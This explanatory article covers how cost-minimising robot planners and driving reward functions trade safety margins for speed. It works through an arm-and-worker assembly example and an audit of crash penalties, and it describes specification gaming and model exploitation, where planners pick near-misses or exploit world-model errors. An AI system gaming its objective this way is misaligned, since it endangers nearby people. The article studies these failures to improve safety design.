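# How cost-minimising robot planners trade safety margins for speed

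## How a robot plans by minimising a cost

A cost-minimising planner is a program that chooses a robot's next actions by searching possible action sequences for the one with the lowest predicted cost. The cost is a single number, calculated by a cost function that engineers write or train. This function adds up whatever they want the robot to avoid, such as delay, wasted energy and collisions. A world model predicts the results of each action sequence, so the planner can compare many possible futures before the robot moves. Control engineers call this method model predictive control, and LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, traces its use of predictive models to the 1950s.

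Planning gets harder when people share the robot's workspace. The human motion predictor, part of the world model, must then forecast where a person will be and when, and the cost function must include both the person's safety and the robot's speed in one sum. A plan's safety margin is the distance or time by which it stays clear of the person beyond what the forecast requires. Adding a margin usually takes time, which the planner is also trying to minimise.

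### An arm, a worker and one fixture

At a small assembly station, a worker sets a metal bracket into a fixture (a clamp that holds a part still), checks that it sits flat, and pulls her hands back. A robot arm then reaches in and takes the bracket away, and the worker loads the next one. A conflict occurs if the arm and the worker are in the same place at the same time, even if no one gets hurt.

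The worker's hands are in the fixture, and the arm is waiting about a second's travel away. The planner has to choose when the arm should enter. If it enters late, the station loses a little output on every bracket, but if it enters too early, the gripper hits her hands.

### The planning cycle

The cycle begins when cameras and joint sensors measure the current positions of the arm, the bracket and the worker. The planner then generates candidate sequences of motion commands, each covering a fixed stretch of the future called the horizon. In this example, the horizon is four seconds, divided into forty steps of a tenth of a second. One candidate holds the arm still for ten steps and then moves it to the fixture, while another holds it still for fifteen steps first.

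For each candidate, the world model predicts how the arm and the worker will move. The arm's motion is easy to predict because it follows from the commands. The predictor has to infer the worker's motion from her posture, her speed and how she has moved before. The simplest output is a point prediction, a single trajectory with no estimate of its error. Here it puts her hands clear of the fixture after 2.0 seconds.

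Next comes the sum. An illustrative cost for this arm is

$$J=\sum_{t=1}^{40}\left(w_{\text{time}}\,u_t+w_{\text{effort}}\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2+w_{\text{prox}}\,p(d_t)\right)$$

where $u_t$ is 1 until the gripper reaches the bracket and 0 afterwards, $a_t$ is the motion command at step $t$, and $p(d_t)$ is a penalty that rises as the predicted distance $d_t$ between arm and worker shrinks. The three weights work as exchange rates: they fix how many seconds of waiting a given closeness is worth.

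Suppose waiting costs 0.1 per step, the trip costs 0.4 in effort whenever it starts, and passing within five centimetres of the worker's hands costs 0.3. A plan that reaches the bracket at 2.0 seconds, just as her hands come out, costs 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.7. A plan that arrives at 2.5 seconds, when her hands are half a metre away, costs 2.5 + 0.4 = 2.9. The planner keeps the first of these two plans because its total cost is lower.

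The robot then executes only the start of the lowest-cost sequence, perhaps a single step, before it takes a new sensor reading and plans again with the horizon shifted forward. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning. It protects against bad forecasts because each cycle replaces the old prediction, but only if the new plan is ready while the arm can still stop.

### Searching for the cheapest sequence

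The number of possible command sequences grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so no planner can try them all. One way to search is gradient descent. If the world model and the cost function are both differentiable, the planner can compute how a small change in each command would affect the total cost. It shifts every command slightly in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats until no small change lowers it further. LeCun considers this efficient where the model and the cost are well-behaved. Where the cost jumps abruptly, he suggests other methods, such as dynamic programming and tree search.

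In a shared workspace, the cost function can have more than one local minimum. Suppose the worker is walking back with the next bracket while the previous one still sits in the fixture. The arm could go in before she arrives or after she has left, but any time in between would cause a conflict. Gradient descent will tend to settle on whichever option is nearer its starting guess, even if the other has a lower cost.

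The cross-entropy method needs no gradients. The planner draws a large batch of candidate sequences at random, usually from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, one for each command at each step. It computes the cost of every candidate and keeps the few with the lowest cost, called the "elites". It then resets the mean and spread of each distribution to match the elites and draws a new batch. After several rounds the distributions have narrowed, and the planner returns their mean. If half the elites have the robot enter before the worker and half after, their mean has it enter while she is there, although later rounds will usually settle on one or the other.

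Search can also fail to find a good plan that exists. *BridgeV2W* (2026) describes a system that uses the cross-entropy method with a video-generating world model. The system did well at picking and placing objects but lagged on tasks that required large rotations of the gripper. The paper attributes most of the error to the search over actions and less to the world model. A bad plan alone is therefore weak evidence that the robot's predictions were bad.

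### LeCun's architecture

LeCun's 2022 position paper, written while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, is still the clearest statement of the whole design. It proposes an architecture but does not present a working robot. A preview published some months earlier, Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), lists six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and the world model predicts how that state may develop. The cost module reduces each predicted state to one number, which LeCun calls energy and likens to discomfort. The actor searches for the action sequence with the lowest total cost and outputs its first action. A short-term memory records states and their costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

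The cost module has two parts. Designers hard-wire the first, the intrinsic cost, and training does not change it. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for force overloads, dangerous heat or chemicals and excessive power consumption, and he also mentions social drives such as finding human pain unpleasant. The second part, the critic, predicts future intrinsic cost. It learns by retrieving old states from memory, along with the intrinsic cost recorded some time after each, and adjusting its estimates to match. The critic lets the planner account for distant consequences without running the world model that far ahead. At the assembly station, a late bracket might hold up the next machine a minute from now, far beyond a four-second planning horizon, and a trained critic could add the predicted cost of that delay to the total.

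LeCun writes the total for a state $s$ as a weighted sum of all these terms:

$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

with $\mathrm{IC}$ for the intrinsic terms and $\mathrm{TC}$ for the trainable ones. The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ and can change them from task to task. So the intrinsic terms are fixed, while how much each one counts is not. A penalty for hurting someone, where a designer includes it, is one addend among several.

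LeCun's later lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), divides the objectives into a task objective, which measures distance from the goal, and immutable "guardrail" objectives, which are meant to ensure safety. Steve Byrnes objects, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, that nobody yet knows how to write intrinsic costs that would ensure safety. The lecture also allows for a world that is not fully predictable: the world model can generate several plausible futures, and the planner can minimise either the average cost across them or the worst-case cost. The 2022 paper explains its planning cycle for the simpler case of one predicted future, as in the fixture example above.

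Planning of this sort is slow, so LeCun proposes training a reactive policy to reproduce the actions that the search found, then acting from the policy directly. A robot built that way could handle timing and closeness as the planner does, without computing a cost when it moves.

### V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA

Working robots now plan this way. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. They then used under 62 hours of robot recordings to train a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, that predicts how a given arm movement will change a scene. Its predictions are lists of numerical features that summarise a picture, rather than pictures themselves.

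An operator supplies an image of the desired result, and the planner searches for the actions whose predicted features are closest to the features of that image. The cost is this distance alone, with no separate term for time, effort or proximity. A person standing beside the fixture would affect the cost only by changing the predicted features. The researchers capped each movement at about 13 centimetres because the training data contained few larger movements.

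The planner searches for actions using the cross-entropy method. In a timed comparison, it drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds, looked one step ahead, and took 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card. The arm executed the first action, and then the planner searched again. On two Franka arms in laboratories that were not in the training data, V-JEPA 2-AC reached a target position in every trial, picked and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%, and grasped a box in only 25%. Each figure averages ten trials in each of two laboratories, so the percentages are rough. In one reaching test, the cost was lowest for a movement in nearly the right direction but about half the correct length. Replanning can correct an error like that if the target stays still.

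In *RoboJEPA*, the successor to V-JEPA 2-AC, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on data from twelve kinds of robot. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor had roughly 300 million parameters. The planner again uses the cross-entropy method with a receding horizon, but its goal is now a single image of the finished task. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The pick-and-place figure is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, but the earlier system received intermediate goal images for that task and RoboJEPA did not.

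RoboJEPA returns one predicted future per action sequence, a point prediction in the sense above. Zholus and colleagues spread the search over several processors and still needed several seconds for a multi-step plan, which they acknowledge is not real time. In that time, the worker at the fixture could finish, step away and come back. The tasks in both papers involve objects and obstacles, and neither paper shows how its planner would behave with a moving person in the way.

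### Specification gaming and model exploitation

The plan with the lowest predicted cost can still be a bad one, for reasons that need different fixes. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the objective's designers did not intend. Model exploitation means choosing a plan because the world model wrongly predicts a good result for it.

Suppose the forecast used for the two fixture plans costed earlier is exactly right, so that her hands leave at 2.0 seconds and the gripper slides in five centimetres behind them. The predicted cost and the true cost, which the plan incurs when executed, are both 2.7. Nothing has malfunctioned. The planner chose the near miss because the designers gave it a cost of 0.3 and gave half a second of waiting a cost of 0.5. This is specification gaming. Doubling the proximity weight would reverse the ranking, with the close pass at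 3.0 and the later entry at 2.9.

Even with the doubled weight and an added penalty of 100 for any conflict, the planner can choose an unsafe plan if its forecast is wrong. The predictor estimates that her hands will be clear at 1.4 seconds, so entering at 1.9 seconds appears to leave the same half-second gap as the careful plan did, at a predicted cost of 1.9 + 0.4 = 2.3. But she stops to straighten the bracket, and her hands stay there until 2.0 seconds. Unless a later sensor reading stops the arm in time, the gripper arrives while her hands are still there, and the true cost is above 102. A higher penalty would not change the plan, because the planner adds the penalty only when it predicts a conflict.

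Comparing predicted with true cost is therefore a useful first test. If the two agree but people still object to the result, the cost function is at fault, whereas a much higher true cost makes the world model suspect. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports the second pattern for a cross-entropy planner on two tasks. As the search went on, the plan's predicted cost kept falling while its true cost levelled off or rose. Planners do not always exploit model errors in this way. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on a simulated task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, but cautions that its models of other environments may be less accurate.

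A planner chooses between options by how its model ranks them, so good average accuracy doesn't guarantee a good choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model with low prediction error can still rank two courses of action in the wrong order. The forecast at the fixture was off by 0.6 seconds.

The test needs care when engineers train the cost function instead of writing it, because the planner's own score can then be wrong too. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied planners guided by scorers trained on preference judgements. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable when used as a target. On a drawer task, the estimated score rose sharply while the true return fell. One drawer scorer passed an ordinary check, with 88% accuracy on judgements held back from training, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation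 of only 0.07 with the true reward.

Neither failure requires intent. The program ranks candidate sequences by cost, and the ranking does not distinguish a sequence that comes first because of a badly set weight or a wrong forecast from one that should come first.

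## Why the cheapest plan leaves little or no safety margin

In the fixture example, the close pass beat the careful plan by 0.2 units of cost. Doubling one weight would have reversed that result, but planners tend to choose small margins under a wide range of weights. Waiting adds time to every cycle, and many cost functions assign no value to the extra distance it provides.

### The edge of a clearance rule

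Suppose the station's engineers replace the proximity penalty with a rule: when the gripper reaches the fixture, it must be at least 20 centimetres from the worker's hands. Waiting still costs 1 unit per second, and the trip takes the same effort whenever it starts. If $t$ is the arrival time and $d(t)$ is the predicted distance between gripper and hands at that moment, the planner has to solve

$$\min_t\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(t)\ge 0.20\ \text{m}$$

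If a plan has the arm arrive when her hands are 30 centimetres away, the arm could arrive a few hundredths of a second sooner and still be more than the required 20 centimetres from them, because her hands move smoothly. Arriving sooner lowers the cost, so the original plan can't have been the cheapest. The same reasoning rules out every plan that leaves more than 20 centimetres, so the cheapest plan arrives at exactly 20 centimetres.

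In the example, her hands were 5 centimetres from the gripper at 2.0 seconds and 50 centimetres away at 2.5 seconds. If she moves them away at a steady 90 centimetres per second, the gap reaches 20 centimetres at about 2.17 seconds. The planner works in tenths of a second, so it would have the gripper arrive at 2.2 seconds, when the gap is 23 centimetres. The three spare centimetres come from the step size, and a finer step would remove them.

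The argument fails if something other than the rule delays the arm. If the arm starts too far away to arrive before 2.4 seconds, the gap will be 41 centimetres. That extra room comes only from the arm's starting position, and faster motors would eliminate it even if the safety settings stayed the same.

The same thing happens with routes. If the worker is standing between the arm and the fixture, the shortest path around her runs like a taut string, straight to the edge of the forbidden zone, along the edge, and then straight on to the fixture. The planner can shorten any path that swings wider.

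A plan at the limit of the 20-centimetre rule is safe if the engineers worked out how wrong the forecast can be and set the distance to cover that error. If they meant 20 centimetres as a bare minimum and expected the robot to stay further away most of the time, they will get the bare minimum on every cycle. The planner also checks the rule against predicted distances, so if she withdraws her hands a quarter of a second late, the 23 centimetres shrink to half a centimetre. If the rule only forbids contact, the cheapest plan leaves no margin and is safe only if she moves exactly as predicted.

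### Penalties that stop at a threshold

A proximity penalty that falls to zero beyond some distance has the same effect as a rule. The original fixture cost was zero beyond five centimetres, and the earlier comparison covered only two arrival times, 2.0 and 2.5 seconds. A planner free to pick any time step would arrive at 2.1 seconds, when her hands would be 14 centimetres away and the penalty would be zero. The total cost would be 2.5, lower than for arriving at 2.0 or 2.5 seconds. Doubling the proximity weight wouldn't change the planner's choice, because doubling a penalty of zero adds nothing.

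A penalty that grows as the gap shrinks still produces no margin beyond the distance at which it reaches zero. Suppose the cost function adds $w$ for every metre by which the gap falls short of 50 centimetres. Each second of waiting adds 1 to the cost and widens the gap by 90 centimetres, which lowers the penalty at a rate of $0.9w$ per second. The arm therefore waits until the gap is exactly 50 centimetres if $w$ is above about 1.1, and otherwise goes in as soon as her hands are out. No value of $w$ makes it wait longer, because the penalty is already zero at 50 centimetres.

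Engineers often square the shortfall, which makes the penalty smooth and easier to optimise by gradient descent. The arm then stops short of the 50-centimetre threshold, because the squared shortfall close to it is so small that removing the rest isn't worth the wait. With a weight of 5, the arm arrives at 39 centimetres.

A penalty that never reaches zero, such as $w/d$, does better because extra distance always reduces it. The optimal gap is then $\sqrt{0.9w}$ metres, which is 30 centimetres for a weight of 0.1 and 42 centimetres for a weight of 0.2. The margin now depends on the weight, but still not on how wrong the forecast might be. With a weight of 0.1, the robot would leave the same 30 centimetres for a worker who always withdraws on time as for one who often fumbles.

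Researchers who train self-driving cars write the same kind of formula with the sign reversed, as a reward that the software learns to maximise. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the simplest safety term in this literature is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. They object that it scores a near-collision the same as safer driving. Other papers use the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles have until they hit each other if neither changes course. They penalise the car only when this time drops below a critical value, so the safety term gives no extra reward for keeping more than the critical time.

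Some rewards come closer to penalising a small safety margin directly. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists terms based on the time between one vehicle leaving a conflict area and another arriving there, which is also the margin that matters at the fixture. Graded terms can help, too. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), the full version of a risk-aware reward cut the collision rate in the densest simulated traffic to 38.8%, which is still high but well below the rate of about 62% with two simpler versions.

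### How long should the arm wait?

A cost function can also include a penalty for the conflict itself, proportional to its probability. The fixture example shows the effect of this penalty, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements from a real station.

Let the arm arrive $m$ seconds after the moment when the predictor expects the worker's hands to be clear, with $m$ at least zero. Each second of waiting costs $c$, and a conflict costs $K$. The total to minimise is

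$$J(m)=c\,m+K\cdot P(\text{worker is later than } m)$$

Setting $c=1$ means that $K$ is the penalty for a conflict, measured in seconds of work. If $K$ is 100, the cost function counts one conflict as equal to 100 seconds of lost production.

If the planner uses a point prediction, the probability in the second term is zero for every $m$, so the cheapest plan has $m=0$ no matter how high $K$ is.

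Suppose her real exit times follow a bell curve centred on the prediction, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3 seconds. She is late half the time, so an arm that goes in at $m=0$ has a 50% chance of meeting her hands if it cannot stop after entering. In practice a fresh sensor reading may stop the arm in time, so the 50% is better read as the share of cycles in which something other than the plan has to prevent a conflict.

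If the predictor reports the scatter, the planner can weigh it. One more second of waiting costs $c$. It also lowers the chance of a conflict, at a rate of $\varphi(m/\sigma)/\sigma$ per second, where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The cheapest wait is the one at which the saving, $K$ times that rate, has fallen to equal $c$:

$$\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)=\frac{c\,\sigma}{K}$$

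With $\sigma=0.3$ and $K=100$, the right-hand side is 0.003. The bell curve drops to that height 3.13 standard deviations from its centre, so the arm waits about 0.94 seconds and the chance of a conflict is about 0.09%. Other prices give other waits:

| Price of a conflict, $K$ (seconds of work) | Cheapest wait (seconds) | Chance of a conflict per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or less | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 23% |
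| 10 | 0.68 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 1.14 | 0.007% |
| 10,000 | 1.31 | 0.0007% |

The top row marks the value of $K$ below which the planner gains nothing by waiting. Waiting reduces the risk fastest at the start, where the bell curve is highest. If $K$ is below $c\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}$, about 0.75 seconds here, even that first reduction is worth less than the time it takes. A planner with a perfect model of its own errors would then choose a plan with a 50% chance of a conflict. If the cost function omits conflicts, $K$ is zero. A theorem on omitted attributes treats this case more generally.

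Further down the table, raising the penalty for a conflict from 100 to 10,000 seconds of work adds only 0.37 seconds to each cycle and cuts conflicts more than a hundredfold, because the tail of a bell curve thins out very fast. A 100-second penalty is low, since it leaves a 0.09% risk of conflict per bracket, or nearly one conflict every shift at a thousand brackets a shift.

The bell curve also understates long delays. Real workers sometimes drop a bracket or stop to answer a question, and those delays are much longer than 0.3 seconds. Suppose that on one cycle in a hundred she stays about three seconds longer than predicted, and that the predictor accounts for this. At $K=100$, accepting the extra 1% risk loses an average of 1 second of work per cycle, while waiting long enough to avoid it loses more than 2. The cheapest plan is therefore to go in after about a second and accept the risk.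 $K$ would have to reach roughly 250 before the longer wait became the better choice. So even with an accurate forecast, a planner can deliberately accept a one-in-a-hundred risk if the penalty for a conflict is set too low.

### An overconfident forecast

The calculation so far has assumed that the planner's estimate of its forecast errors is accurate. Suppose the predictor estimates a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds when the true value is 0.3 seconds. With $K=100$, the planner waits 0.35 seconds and calculates a conflict risk of 0.03%. The actual risk is 12%, more than 400 times as high.

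Comparing predicted with true cost would reveal the mistake. The plan's predicted cost is about 0.37 seconds of work per cycle, including the expected cost of conflicts. The true average is about 12.8 seconds, nearly all of it from conflicts. A higher $K$ helps a little by making the arm wait longer, but it can't make up for a spread that is three times too small. At $K=10{,}000$ the arm would wait 0.46 seconds, and the risk would still be over 6%.

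Overstating the spread does much less harm than understating it. If the predictor overstates the spread by a factor of two, the arm waits 1.74 seconds instead of 0.94, and the station loses 0.7 seconds per cycle compared with the best plan. If it understates the spread by the same factor, the arm waits half a second, runs a risk of nearly 5%, and loses the equivalent of 4.2 seconds. An engineer who is unsure how good the predictor is should therefore lean towards a wide spread, though calibrating the predictor is better still. Searching over thousands of candidate plans adds a further bias, because the search tends to select plans whose forecasts are too favourable.

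### What driving researchers charged for a crash

Someone has to choose how large a penalty a planner assigns to a conflict. The closest thing to a survey of such choices is *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), which examined the reward functions in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning, in which software learns to act by trial and error, to self-driving cars. Knox, Allievi and colleagues included every such paper they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and several from venues that specialise in driving. They treat designing a reward and designing a planner's cost function as equivalent problems.

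Knox and colleagues picked ten of the papers for close study. Only one had fully described its reward, time step, discount factor and the conditions that end a drive, so getting the details took some correspondence. The simplest test was to calculate the total reward for two imaginary drives, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. They presume that anyone with a reasonable stake would rather the car stayed parked.

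The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions (collisions appear to be impossible in the tenth paper's task). Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total reward, or six if we exclude the one from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by the standards of real roads.

One reward function for city driving gives up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second and deducts 0.1 for the time passed. It deducts 10 points for a collision, which the car can recover in about two-tenths of a second of good driving. By the audit's estimate, driving halfway and crashing scores 601.5, while staying parked until time runs out scores −50. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, the same as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress.

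Nobody seems to have intended these exchange rates. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the software learned to drive acceptably. Weights chosen this way reflect what worked for one algorithm in one simulator. Knox and colleagues suspect that this tuning also explains why they saw no catastrophic loopholes in the trained cars, because the researchers would have noticed them and retuned the reward. So a car trained on a crash-tolerant reward function did not necessarily crash a lot, though the reward would not have been what prevented the crashes.

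### Indifference points

Ranking the parked car above a certain crash is a minimal requirement for a reward function. To find out how much risk the two remaining reward functions would permit, Knox and colleagues used the indifference point, a standard tool from utility theory. This is the probability of success at which a gamble and a safe alternative have the same value.

In the fixture example, the cost is 4.0 if the arm stays out for the whole four-second horizon. If it goes in at 2.5 seconds, the cost is 2.9 when the worker is clear and 102.9 when she isn't, assuming a conflict penalty of 100. The expected costs of the two options are equal when $2.9p+102.9(1-p)=4.0$, which gives a success probability $p$ of 0.989. The planner therefore chooses going in at 2.5 seconds over staying out whenever the chance of a conflict is below 1.1%.

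For driving, the safe alternative is to stay parked. If $G$ is the total reward for a drive, the indifference point satisfies

$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{success})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Knox and colleagues then converted $p$ into a distance, so that they could compare it with human driving records. For every drive that ends in a crash there are $p/(1-p)$ successful ones, and the crashed drive covers half the route. The distance driven per collision is therefore

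$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times\text{route length}$$

A reward function for crossing road junctions gives 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for staying put until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. On average, crossing scores better than staying put if the probability of success is above 0.835, which means the car crashes less often than about one time in six. The route is about 20 metres long, so a car at that limit would have a collision every 0.11 kilometres.

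The other function belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. It is stricter, with an indifference point of 0.962, or about one crash in 26 drives. Over a 40-metre route, that comes to one collision every 1.02 kilometres. (The article prints −515.71 as LeTS-Drive's total for a crash, but its own formula gives about −2,342, and only the larger penalty produces the printed indifference point.)

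For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the American rate of police-reported crashes among drivers aged 16 and 17, who crash most often per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk from being over the legal alcohol limit. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than this benchmark. Even under LeTS-Drive's, the most cautious, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the benchmark would be acceptable. Their 2021 preprint put that figure at 4,666, but the rest of the result is the same in both versions.

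The comparison is rough, as they acknowledge. Counting collisions per kilometre also disadvantages a car moving through a crowd at walking pace, because it has far more chances to hit someone in each kilometre than a car on a highway. But a factor of 2,000 is large enough that a big difference would remain after allowing for this.

An indifference point depends on the alternative as well as on the penalty. The junction reward subtracts 0.05 per second and 10 for a collision, so a crash counts as much as 200 seconds of delay. In LeTS-Drive, a crash counts as much as about 2,300 seconds. Both figures are higher than the 100 seconds in the fixture example, yet the junction reward still favours crossing when up to one crossing in six ends in a crash, because the alternative is to sit still for 20 seconds and miss the bonus for arriving. In some of the junction tests, where the car's view was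 blocked, the time limit was 60 seconds. With everything else unchanged, that longer limit, presumably not intended as a safety setting, would lower the score for parking to −3 and double the tolerated crash rate to about 35%.

A real car at a junction can also wait for a gap in the traffic, which carries a much smaller penalty than never crossing. For that decision, the crash penalty measured in seconds is the better guide. If a crash counts as 200 seconds of delay, waiting one more second is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a crash by at least half a percentage point.

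To set a defensible price for a conflict, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without arbitrary weights. They point out that governments already do this for deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. Suppose an hour of the station's time is worth 100 dollars. Then $K=100$ values a conflict at 2.78 dollars. Even if only one conflict in 100,000 were fatal, the deaths alone would justify a price of 116 dollars per conflict, or about 4,200 seconds of work. At that price, the arm would wait 1.25 seconds instead of 0.94. The right price is higher still, because this estimate leaves out non-fatal injuries.

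### Would a higher penalty stop the car from moving?

One practical argument for low collision penalties is that high ones can prevent a car from learning to drive. A car that is just starting to learn crashes constantly. If every crash carries a huge penalty, not driving at all may earn the best score possible with its present skills. The software then stops exploring and never learns to drive well enough for driving to score better.

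Knox and colleagues accept that the problem exists but think the defence confuses defining the task with training the driver. The reward function defines the task, so it should describe what people want from a finished driver. How harshly to punish a beginner is a training question, and the answer changes as the beginner improves. A penalty just strong enough to discourage crashes early on will be too weak later. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive tolerably, or starting with a low collision weight and raising it to its true value during training. They don't test either approach, and they leave it to future work to show that software can learn under a reward that passes their tests.

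The defence is weaker for a planner like the one at the fixture, which doesn't learn by crashing. A high penalty wouldn't freeze this arm either. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, a $K$ of one million gives a wait of only 1.6 seconds. A high penalty would keep the arm out permanently only if the planner were far less certain about the worker.

It is unclear how far the audit applies to working robots, because it covered research reward functions, written mostly for simulators, rather than those used by car companies or robot manufacturers. Knox and colleagues also excluded cost functions from the planning and control literature. Their results show that capable researchers can set the penalty for a crash absurdly low without noticing, but not how often engineers do so in products, where people other than the designers may check the numbers.

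### Reward functions since the audit

No later audit seems to have repeated the test on a comparable set of papers. Abouelazm and colleagues address a similar topic, but they sort reward terms into categories such as safety, progress and comfort, and they cite the crash-or-park result without recalculating it. They argue that the weaknesses they found also apply to the objective functions of conventional planners.

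In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), the car earns 25 points for reaching its destination and loses 10 for hitting another vehicle. It loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for running off the road. If staying parked earned nothing and only these terms counted, driving would score better than parking as long as the car hit a pedestrian on fewer than five trips in eight. The reward alone would therefore do little to protect pedestrians, but the whole method may do more, because safe reinforcement learning commonly limits risk by means outside the reward.

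*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a safer form of reward. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides with anything during a stretch, it scores −5 for that stretch and gets no credit for the progress it made or for anything that might have come afterwards. A parked car makes no progress and so scores about zero, barring other penalties, so staying parked always scores higher than a plan that is certain to crash. The audited rewards mostly failed because they let the car keep what it had earned before the crash.

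Engineers can check for that failure before training begins. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) writes the reward function as a small state machine and uses verification software to search for sequences of events in which other rewards make up for a safety penalty. Designers can then fix the fault that each sequence reveals.

Researchers still disagree about whether a reward should include closeness at all. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a collision penalty with a graded term for risky driving, such as a short time to collision. Knox and colleagues are wary of such terms. They advise designers to measure outcomes and leave the software to work out how to achieve them, and they class a reward for keeping away from other vehicles as a hint about behaviour. Judging by the fixture arithmetic, whether a reward needs a proximity term depends on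 the forecast. When the forecast included an estimate of its own error, a penalty for conflicts alone made the planner wait nearly a second. With a point prediction, the same penalty had no effect, and only a proximity term would have kept the arm back.

Someone has to set the weights either way. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes asking people which of two outcomes they prefer and discarding every set of weights inconsistent with their answers. Asking whether it is better to crash or stay parked would rule out the worst of the audited rewards. It wouldn't distinguish a $K$ of 100 from a $K$ of 10,000, since both rank the parked car first. To do that, the designers would have to ask about risk directly, for instance whether the arm should go in with a 1% chance of hitting someone or lose four seconds.

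## How search finds the errors in a prediction

The calculation of waiting times for the fixture assumed that forecast errors are random, whichever plan the planner picks. Search undermines that assumption, since a plan's predicted cost can be low either because the plan is good or because the prediction is too low. The more plans the planner compares, the more chances it has to find one whose cost is underestimated.

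### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They showed that choosing this way causes the recommended option to turn out worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Suppose the arm's planner compares $n$ plans that would all truly cost 2.9. Each predicted cost is off by an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma=0.3$. The planner picks the lowest prediction, and on average that prediction is

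$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_i \hat J_i\right]=2.9-\sigma\,e_n$$

where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. The term $\sigma e_n$ is the expected disappointment, the amount by which the true cost will exceed the predicted one.

| Plans compared, $n$ | $e_n$ | Lowest predicted cost | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.65 | 0.25 |
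| 10 | 1.54 | 2.44 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.15 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.93 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.74 | 1.16 |

This predictor would show no bias if tested on plans picked at random. But when the planner chooses from a thousand candidates, the predicted time saving is too high by almost a second on average. Although this error grows slowly with the number of candidates $n$ and never exceeds $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$, planners compare many plans. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, drew 8,000 samples for each action.

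The table overstates the problem for most planners because similar plans share errors. If the errors of any two plans have a correlation of $\rho$, the disappointment is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.9, the disappointment for a thousand plans falls from 0.97 to 0.31. If every plan had the same error, searching would add no bias.

The expected disappointment also shrinks when the options' true values differ. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) tabulates it for three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.85 when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. (The original article gave the middle figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error.) The curse is therefore worst when the options are nearly tied, and a search that works well ends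 up comparing nearly tied plans.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: start from what plans of this kind usually cost and treat each estimate as evidence of limited strength. If true costs are spread around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and an estimate $\hat J$ has an error of standard deviation $\sigma$, the adjusted estimate is

$$\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat J-\mu)$$

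If $\mu=2.9$ and $\tau=0.3$, a daring plan with a predicted cost of 2.0 and an error of 0.6 has an adjusted cost of 2.72. A familiar plan with a predicted cost of 2.6 and an error of 0.1 has an adjusted cost of 2.63, so the planner chooses it. If all the errors were the same size, the adjustment would correct the planner's cost estimates without changing its choice. To choose better, the planner needs error estimates that distinguish its reliable predictions from its unreliable ones.

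### Planning as an attack on the robot's own model

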